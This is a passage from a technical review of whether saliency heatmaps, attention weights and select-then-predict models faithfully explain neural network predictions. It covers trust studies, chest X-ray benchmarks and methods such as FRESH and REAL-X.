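Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing pixels in order, starting with the highest ranked, and recording the network's confidence. They also started from a blank image and restored pixels in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller than for a rival training method in the first test and 35.3% larger in the second.

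The headline claim of a gain of over 35% is based on these figures, but the rival method is a weak comparison. It guides the heatmap with regions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and those regions are often wrong. Compared with ordinary training, which uses no guidance, the improvements were only 13.6% for removal and 6.4% for insertion. Together, the figures imply that the rival's area under the removal curve was about 40% larger than that of ordinary training, which is a worse result. Much of the headline gain therefore comes from the rival's poor performance.

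In their October paper, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours in MRI scans. They added a loss term that rewarded Grad-CAM maps that stayed consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. They used tumour masks only to score the maps afterwards.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistency | Better result |
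|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | consistency |
| Share of the score in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | consistency |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | consistency |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | ordinary |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | neither |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but the three faithfulness tests led to three different conclusions. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the standard deviations across the five splits of the data, which were 0.06 to 0.07. Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, so they can't rule out a modest gain in faithfulness. They are right on the narrower point that a better match with the tumour doesn't establish such a gain.

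The two results are compatible. CAMAL trains directly on object masks, which may change what the network relies on, while the October study trains for consistency. But both comparisons are between different networks, and the removal score depends on the network as well as its heatmap. A network that loses confidence whenever any part of an image is missing will get a good removal score even with a random map. Comparing each map with random rankings for the same network, as Basu and Chakraborty did for text, would separate the network's effect on the score from the heatmap's.

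Neither study can count false negatives, because a mask shows where the object is, not what the network used. Earlier work found that the tumour type in the brain scan dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate on average, but less than 6% of the score fell on the tumour. The maps may be poor, or they may correctly show that the networks used something else. If further training moved the maps onto the tumour while the networks kept using the rest of the scan, the maps would look better to a doctor but hide the problem. CAMAL's penalty carries the same risk, because Grad-CAM scores positions in a late layer, where the vectors can contain information from the background.

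### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features prove that false negatives occur in accurate models after ordinary training, but not how common they are when no features are planted. In the beer reviews, the articles were the only evidence and appeared throughout the text. A real review contains many weaker clues that overlap and modify each other. The experiment can't show whether attention would do better there, because sentiment words are more distinctive than articles, or worse, because more of the evidence is redundant.

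The networks are also unusual, and Rao and colleagues concede that typical networks don't keep the photographs fully disconnected. In a typical network, the logit for a dog may legitimately respond to a similar dog in another corner of the grid, so nobody can tell whether a bright patch there is an error. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about natural data in general, because people most want a heatmap to find shortcuts they don't know about, and so have no known answer to check it against.

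They advise developers to do a "dry run" before explaining the real model, by training similar models that must use certain known features and checking that the heatmaps highlight them. If the heatmaps fail this test, the developer has a good reason not to trust pale regions in the real model's heatmap. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the features the developer chose to include. For example, SHAP tracked the networks' growing reliance on watermarks but not on the other artifacts, so a developer who tested only watermarks would have trusted it too much.

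## Effects on trust and on practice

The criticism has changed what researchers claim for heatmaps more than it has reduced their use. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal and comes from position papers, a thesis, and descriptions of heatmaps in reports on particular systems. None of the works below measured the same people's trust in heatmaps before and after the critical papers of 2018 and 2019, so they can't show how far trust fell. The studies with human participants instead tested whether heatmaps help people judge a model or predict its behavior.

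### Changing advice about attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention as an explanation when input saliency methods exist. These methods (gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion) aim to score how much each word mattered to a prediction. They observed that the goal of most papers in the debate was to get exactly such scores, apparently for model developers, who need faithfulness more than plausibility.

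Their main argument is that saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point in it, by which time the encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Attention isn't much more convenient, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who treats gradients as the standard could use them instead.

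Bastings and Filippova argued convincingly against using attention as an explanation, but less convincingly for using saliency methods instead. When Madsen and colleagues later masked words and retrained, attention did better than the gradient on all five datasets for BiLSTMs, the kind of model that dominated the debate. Bastings and Filippova conceded that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores for separate words can't fully explain a deep non-linear model.

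A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures saliency, or how much the feature's present value contributes to the output. A feature with a value of zero, such as a black pixel coded as 0, is therefore blank on a gradient-times-input heatmap, even if changing it would change the output.

Bastings and Filippova still considered the role of attention heads a perfectly good research topic, and they cited an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. Two years later, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022) and ended with what they saw as the most promising ways to use attention as an explanation.

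### Justified trust

An explanation that makes people trust a model more is harmful if the model is wrong. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) therefore measured whether people knew when to trust an image classifier. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct predictions that a person expects to be correct. Justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the person expects to be errors. Someone who thinks the model is always right scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A third measure, reliance, is proportional to the sum of the two.

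The 180 participants came from a university psychology pool, had no background in computer vision, and were randomly assigned to nine groups. Everyone saw images of birds with VGG-16's predictions. One group saw no explanations, five saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

The heatmap groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance from the group without explanations. On average, they rated the heatmaps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The other explanations averaged between 6.1 and 7.4, and two of them led to significantly higher trust and reliance than the heatmaps did.

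The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad. Akula and Zhu call these methods "attention based" because they highlight regions, but despite the study's title, none of the heatmaps showed attention weights. The study therefore provides little evidence about the weights that Jain and Wallace examined.

The null result is also weaker than the title suggests. With about 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper states the result for trust but doesn't give the scores. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier work, that heatmaps are faithful for image classification. If the heatmaps they used were not, the experiment can't show that faithful heatmaps fail to help.

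### Predicting what a model will do

In a larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly. They reasoned that people who understand a model should be able to predict its answers on new images. Of their 1,150 online participants, 723 passed the screening for the three main experiments, leaving about 30 per condition.

Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a heatmap could reveal the answer. The researchers divided each heatmap group's accuracy by the accuracy of a group that had studied without heatmaps. After the second round on photographs of wolves and huskies, for example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps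 were right 85.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.29.

The table shows the average ratio over the three rounds, and asterisks mark statistically significant improvements. The control was a model-independent map of visually striking regions.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
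| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

One model had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, and heatmaps helped people notice this. Heatmaps also helped non-experts learn how a model distinguished two plant families by their leaves. No heatmap helped people predict when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

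Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A highlighted ear, for example, doesn't show whether the model is responding to a pointed shape or a round one. In support of this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but the study used only three pairs of classes, so the foxes may have been hard for some other reason.

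They also compared usefulness with a faithfulness score from a pixel-removal test like the one Hundal and colleagues used. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores.

The study does not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores are a flawed measure of it and a heatmap can be useful without being complete. Someone who sees snow highlighted in every image the model labels "wolf" can predict the model's output quite well, even if the heatmap gives low scores to a dozen other features the model used. The study is good evidence that people can learn something from high-scoring regions, but it didn't test whether they drew the right conclusions about low-scoring ones.

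Fel, who shared first authorship of the study, later drew a fairly pessimistic lesson from this work. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2024), presents two new attribution methods, one of which needed half the computing time of its best rivals. It then reports that such methods revealed biases in simple cases but gave real users little help in complex ones. Fel went on to develop methods that try to identify the visual concepts a model has learned. This loss of confidence is significant because Fel builds heatmap methods, but it is still one researcher's change of mind.

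### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Misplaced trust could do the most harm in medicine, where researchers have mostly checked heatmaps against experts' judgments. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied eight saliency methods to networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia on chest X-rays. They tested how well the bright pixels matched the areas marked as abnormal, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one test.

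The match score ranged from 0 to 1, rising as a map covered more of the marked area and falling as it covered more outside that area.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all training and validation markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the area | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row shows the result for one fixed picture, the same for every patient, which beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality train a network to do that.

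Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its brightest pixel fell inside the first two radiologists' outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point chosen by the second group.

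The gap was especially large for support devices. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would rank the one with the device higher 97% of the time, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM's low resolution may be part of the problem. Its map had 14 × 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 143 pixels on each side.

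Saporta and colleagues leave the cause open. The network may have used something other than the device, and the heatmap may have shown this correctly. Or the network may have used the device and the heatmap failed to show it, in which case a hospital might reject a sound model because of a faulty heatmap. Both the network and the heatmap could also be at fault. An outline can't distinguish these cases, just as the tumour masks couldn't for Akter and colleagues.

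Good agreement is just as ambiguous. The fixed picture in the table matched the pneumonia markings fairly well, even though it contains no information about any network. XRAI had the best match of the eight methods, but its maps failed the randomization test on both datasets. That test used SSIM, which is biased towards noisy maps, so XRAI may be somewhat better than the result suggests. A high agreement score shows that a map is good at localization, and a radiologist will probably find the map plausible, but neither is enough to make it faithful to the network.

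An accurate heatmap may look wrong to an expert. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists tend to outline the whole heart, while heatmaps typically highlight only the edges that matter most to the network. The pale middle of the heart then looks like an error, whether or not the network used that region.

Researchers still test explanations by asking experts to judge them. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, one radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from an older type of network and judged that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper treats such ratings as evidence that its own model offers better explainability. The ratings are reasonable evidence about localization, although they come from only one person.

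Clinicians don't seem to share researchers' doubts about guided backpropagation. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated it highly, although its maps barely depend on the predicted class. This isn't surprising, because nobody can see that flaw in a single clean picture. In another study they cite, adding a heatmap to a model's prediction did not improve clinicians' interpretations any further.

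### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for continuing to use heatmaps is that they suggest hypotheses that are easy to test. A developer who sees the snow behind a wolf highlighted might suspect that the model relies on the snow, and can check by replacing it and running the model again. If the heatmap was wrong, the developer has lost a few minutes. Most of the evidence about false negatives doesn't undermine this use, because it relies on the regions that are highlighted, as long as nobody concludes that a model is sound because no suspicious region is highlighted.

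Some medical researchers are similarly modest about their heatmaps. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a system that screens chest X-rays of US-bound immigrants and refugees for signs of tuberculosis. The developers examined a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps as a rough guide to where the abnormalities were. They called this step "primarily exploratory" because they had no expert markings to compare the maps with.

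Others present heatmaps with fewer reservations. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review, says gradient maps can show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, and cites a brain-tumour classifier whose maps traced the tumour. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* says methods that combine gradients with a network's internal activity, such as Grad-CAM, have become more common in medical image analysis. Saporta and colleagues noted in 2022 that many large vendors of chest X-ray software used localization methods to display findings. These are authors' observations rather than counts, but they all suggest the methods remain in ordinary use.

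### A 2026 radiology model and its warning

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can accept the criticism of heatmaps and still use them. Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a language model that reads X-rays and drafts radiology reports, but it isn't cleared for clinical use. Its developers at Harrison.ai built a tool that overlays several kinds of heatmap on the X-ray, including Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention maps.

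The report warns that attention weights alone are not faithful explanations (Jain and Wallace), but that they are not meaningless either (Wiegreffe and Pinter). It describes the methods as exploratory. Mall and colleagues offer several maps because gradients and attention fail in different ways, and they trust a region more when the maps agree. This is sensible up to a point, but maps that score positions deep inside a network can all share the error that mixing causes.

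One of their examples shows how a heatmap can help with debugging. They gave the model a fake chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model called the apple a breast prosthesis and gave the same answer when challenged. The heatmap was brightest on the apple, which suggests that the model misread the apple itself and wasn't misled by something elsewhere in the picture.

Mall and colleagues were less cautious in the numerical evaluation than in the warning. They counted a hit when the highlighted region fell within the area that experts had marked.

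| X-rays | Correct answers | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Bones with fractures marked | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| Chests with findings marked | 61.2% | 90.2% |

Mall and colleagues take the chest result as evidence that the heatmaps show which regions the model uses, since they marked the right place even when the model's answer was wrong. But the fixed picture in the study by Arun and colleagues also marked the right place fairly often, and Mall and colleagues don't compare their hit rates with such a baseline. The figures are also a good reason not to be reassured by a well-placed heatmap. The model was wrong on 38.8% of the chest X-rays and the heatmap was in the wrong place on only 9.8%, so on at least 29% of the X-rays the heatmap was in the right place but the answer was wrong.

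Mall and colleagues liken the cases where the highlighted region misses a fracture to search errors, in which a radiologist never looks at the abnormality. They are inferring from a low score that the model ignored the fracture, although they had just warned against reading attention as a faithful explanation. Their own figures count against this inference, because on at least 11.5% of the bone X-rays the model answered correctly even though the highlighted region missed the fracture. The model may have used the fracture through vectors at other positions, or it may have relied on something else in the image.

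The researchers apply a stricter standard elsewhere in their report. They note that a finding can be readable from the model's internal vectors without the model using it, so they altered those vectors and measured whether the output changed. They could test the heatmaps similarly, by covering the fracture in the cases where the heatmap was pale over it and asking the model again.

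## Models that predict only from selected features

A model may use words that have low scores in a heatmap. One solution is a select-then-predict model, which has two parts. A selector reads the whole input and chooses some of its features, and a separate predictor makes the prediction from those features alone. The selection serves as the explanation, and readers don't have to interpret low scores because the predictor never receives the unselected words.

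### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model for text three years before the dispute about attention. It learns which words to select without anyone marking the important ones. During training, the selector gives each word a probability and draws a random selection z, in which z_t is 1 if word t stays and 0 if it goes. The predictor reads the remaining words, and training minimizes

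cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The second term adds a penalty for every word kept. The third adds one every time the selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues mostly set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Keeping the six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the middle of a beer review then adds 6λ₁ + 2 × 2λ₁ = 10λ₁, while six scattered words add 6λ₁ + 12 × 2λ₁ = 30λ₁. Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient, so training samples a few selections and makes those with a lower total loss more likely.

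People had marked which sentences in about 1,000 beer reviews dealt with appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96% of the words the selector kept came from sentences marked for that aspect, compared with 81% of the words an attention model weighted most. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. The predicted ratings were almost as accurate as those of a model given the full reviews. These percentages measure plausibility, because they compare the selected words with people's markings. The selection is faithful by design, since the predictor received only the selected words.

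Discarding text can improve a model's results. In a task of finding similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users, using only the words kept by a selector, about 12% of the text, gave a score of 54.6 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 53.0 using the full text.

### Training the two parts separately

The two sides of the 2019 dispute over attention came together on this design. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, are the four authors of the opposing papers. Their version, FRESH, avoids training by trial:

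1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and use its attention weights or gradients to score every word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words of each text, or its highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the length.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The scores from the first step may be quite wrong about which features the first classifier uses. That could make the selection less useful, but the second classifier still receives only the selected text. Attention weights that fail as an explanation of the first classifier can therefore still be good enough to choose the text.

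The table shows F1 scores averaged over five random seeds, for the better-scoring variants of each method.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AG News) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
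| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores dropped the most on SST, where sentences average 17 words and the predictor gets only three or four of those words. The main problem with joint training was instability. Its SST scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the seed, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The best joint run beat FRESH, but joint training did not reliably produce that result. Jain and colleagues also had to try 20 penalty settings for the joint method, and many of those runs kept either the whole text or none of it.

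People judged the sentiment of 100 film reviews from short passages. They were right 92% of the time with the passages FRESH kept and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, so the discarded text evidently contained plenty of evidence too. FRESH's predictor ignored that text because it never received it, which doesn't show that the text was uninformative.

### Masking an image before its patches mix

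Many image models described as using only selected regions process the whole image first and then multiply the resulting vectors by a mask. By then, the vector of a selected patch may already contain information from the background, as in the earlier mixing example. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask to the input instead.

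The first stage reads the whole image, because finding an object often requires seeing its surroundings. It uses the method of *PDiscoFormer* (2024), which compares each patch's vector with a set of learned prototypes and assigns the patch to one of several parts or to the background. Training uses only class labels and extra loss terms that encourage coherent parts. The first stage then merges the parts into a single binary mask s.

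The second stage is another vision transformer, which starts again from the image. In every layer, it adds a number M_ij to the attention score between patches i and j before the softmax:

M_ij = 0 if s_i = s_j = 1, and −∞ otherwise

Since e to the power of −∞ is zero, an unselected patch gets a weight of exactly zero. This holds from the first layer onwards, so the selected patches receive no information from the rest of the image. A binary mask would normally prevent the first stage from learning from the second stage's errors, so training uses the binary mask to make predictions and a soft version to compute gradients.

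The hardest test used 200 bird species. The models were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images with the birds moved onto misleading backgrounds. The two learned masks in the table use four parts.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Accuracy, misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, fully fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Late mask, trained on human outlines | 90.7% | 74.8% |
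| Late mask, learned from class labels | 89.1% | 76.0% |
| Early mask, learned from class labels | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Early mask, trained on human outlines | 91.4% | 88.8% |

The models with masks trained on human outlines give the cleanest comparison. Applying the mask early instead of late raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds by 14 points and barely changed it on ordinary ones. Evidently, a good outline of the bird was not enough when the vectors inside it still contained information about the background. Using a soft mask in the second stage lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the practical benefit comes from masking early. But a soft mask lets a little of every region through, so it can't guarantee that the model ignores the background.

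A strict mask can still select the wrong features. In chest X-rays, a drainage tube is often a sign of a collapsed lung that doctors have already treated. For the group of X-rays where such shortcuts mislead most, early masking raised the AUC (the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one) from 48.1% to 65.9%. One of the selected parts covered the centre of the chest, where tubes are common, and dropping it raised the AUC to 67.3%. Dropping a part from the late-masking model left its AUC at 48.1%. The advantage of early masking is that a user who removes a region knows the second stage has no access to it.

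The guarantee covers the merged region as a whole, not each part, because information still passes between the bird's head and wing in the second stage. In 2026 work on information leaking between parts, Aniraj and colleagues process each part in a separate stream, so once the mask is fixed, the head's vector depends only on the head's pixels.

### Why exact zeros in attention are not enough

Sparse attention is a simpler way to exclude some of the attention layer's inputs from the prediction. Sparsemax, a replacement for softmax, returns the set of valid weights closest to the raw scores, and many of them are exactly zero. For the scores 2, 0 and −1 from the earlier softmax example, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. If the attention layer sits on top of an encoder, however, the zeros remove hidden states, not words. The encoder has already mixed information between words, so a word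 whose hidden state is removed can still affect the prediction through the hidden states that remain.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They measured how evenly the input words influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ran from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. So even when attention selected only a few hidden states, those states still depended on many words. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and the words' importance scores fell as attention became sparser.

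Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention encourages the encoder to mix words more. The main point doesn't depend on this, and their own results offer little support for it, since mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons.

Sparsity throughout a network is more promising. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a small transformer for adding two-digit numbers that attends first to the digits it has to add, and then to the carry only when there is one. An ordinary transformer also got the sums right, but its attention was spread across the whole input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune an already trained language model as the method's main limitation. If every layer is sparse, one can at least trace which tokens have a route to the output.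 But a model usually computes its attention weights from the tokens, so a token with no route to the output may still have helped determine which tokens have one.

### What the design guarantees

Select-then-predict models have the same gap. Let S(x) be the selection that the selector makes from input x, and P the predictor. The output is

ŷ = P(S(x), the selected features of x)

As long as S(x) stays the same, replacing an unselected feature cannot change ŷ. The predictor therefore ignores the unselected features in the strict sense. The whole model may still depend on them, because changing an unselected feature can change S(x).

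Suppose a selector passes only one word of each film review to a predictor. The selector detects whether the review is positive or negative, then keeps "the" from "the film was a triumph" and "a" from "the film was a disaster". The predictor learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative, and it is right every time. Both words appear in both reviews, so the selected word does not explain the prediction. "Triumph" looks ignored because the predictor never receives it, but replacing it with "disaster" changes which word the selector keeps and so reverses the prediction.

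The penalty Lei and colleagues use does not stop the selector from signalling the label through an arbitrary word. Keeping "the" incurs the same penalty as keeping "triumph", and a smaller one than keeping a longer phrase that is real evidence, such as "not as good as I had hoped". Attention weights can carry the label in a similar way, but here the problem remains even though the predictor sees only the selected words.

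### Evidence that selections carry the label

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. The selector kept only one of each image's 784 pixels, yet the predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, so the selector must have recognized the digit itself and encoded it in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same selections to a predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels, which could not have learned this code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing.

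They also prove that joint training rewards this. The best solution keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and every extra feature kept adds to the penalty. Retraining tests such as ROAR don't catch the problem, because a retrained predictor can learn the code too.

Joint training can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A patient's risk may depend on heart scans if troponin is abnormal and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan, then pass on only that scan. In artificial data with one feature that played troponin's role, three joint methods selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs, although it mattered for all of them. These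 omissions are false negatives, even though the model's predictor is faithful by construction.

Evidence from ordinary text models is weaker. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words.

| Task | Random guessing | Positions from joint training (Lei and colleagues) | Positions from FRESH |
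|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Results of medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |

The positions of the selected words reveal something about the decision, especially after joint training, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses them. The link may also have innocent explanations. For example, reviewers who liked a film may put their verdict in a different place from those who didn't. The trials result for FRESH may mean nothing, since about 39% of those texts have the most common label and always guessing that label might do as well.

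The selector in FRESH is less likely to encode the label in its choice of text, because it gets no feedback from the predictor. But the predictor still trains on the selected text, so it can learn any accidental correlation between the selection and the label.

### Attempts to prevent it

One remedy, from Yu, Chang and colleagues in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), is to add a second model that predicts the label from the unselected words, and to penalize the selector when that model succeeds. A selector that kept only "the" would be penalized because the second model could use "triumph" to predict the label.

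They tried it on beer reviews with Lei and colleagues' selector and with one that first predicts the label from the full text, then chooses words that match that label. A model given all the words was 87.1% accurate.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
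| Label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label first, with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the penalty, the label-first selector was almost as accurate as the full text, but it was probably encoding the label in its choice of text. The text it left out predicted the label better than the text left out by a random selection, whereas removing real evidence should have made the remainder less informative. The penalty largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The selections still missed some evidence, since the remaining text predicted the label 73.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

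Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, stops the predictor from learning a code by training it only on random selections, in which each feature has a 50% chance of staying. The predictor therefore learns what "the" indicates across all reviews, which is almost nothing, so the selector has to find words that are informative in themselves. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate one. Two other joint methods fell from about 93% with their own predictors to between 50% and 57% with the separate one. REAL-X also selected the deciding feature every time in the artificial data.

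Aniraj and colleagues constrain the shape of the selection with extra loss terms. These make the first stage choose coherent parts that are the same across classes, which leaves less room for an arbitrary code. Without those terms and with a single part, accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 80.2%. The terms help, but it is unclear why. The simpler selector may have signalled the class through its mask or just included more background. Judging the masks with a separately trained predictor, as Jethani and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

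None of these remedies shows why the selector chose particular features. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor would also classify the review as negative, and the user would never learn about the selector's bias. Training the predictor on random selections wouldn't help, because "disappointed" is evidence of a negative review.

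In their alternative, the model first predicts from the full text, then selects words as evidence for that decision, and then verifies the selection. This keeps the original model's accuracy and makes clear that the highlighted words support a decision already made. But it no longer guarantees that the model predicts only from the selected words, since the first prediction could have used any word in the text.

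### Accuracy, stability and large pretrained models

Models that predict only from selected features often lose little accuracy. FRESH lost between 0.01 and 0.09 in F1 with the best of four variants, but the worst variant lost 0.22 on SST. Aniraj and colleagues' model scored 84.3% on ImageNet, compared with 84.6% for a model with the same pretrained backbone and no mask.

Stability depends mostly on how the selector and the classifier are trained. FRESH is stable because it trains each part separately. Yu and colleagues trained the parts jointly, but on the Ubuntu questions they first had to train a classifier on the full text, then the selector, before training everything together. Even then, the best results often came after only a few rounds of joint training, which may have left the selector undertrained.

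The extra computation is manageable. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that their two stages need about 30% more operations per image than one ordinary transformer if the object covers 30% of the picture. Both stages start from a pretrained network, but training them on ImageNet took about 34 hours on eight A100 processors. The text experiments used much smaller language models than today's. FRESH used BERT-sized networks and fine-tuned only their top two layers.

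A bigger limitation is that the design explains a new model rather than the original one. FRESH's selections are faithful to the classifier from the third step, but not necessarily to the one from the first. Someone who wants to know why an existing system rejected a loan application can't find out by training a different system. Without access to an existing language model's weights, one can still put a selector in front of it and send it only the selected text, so that it can't use the rest. But the model may answer differently when given the full text, and the selection doesn't explain that answer.
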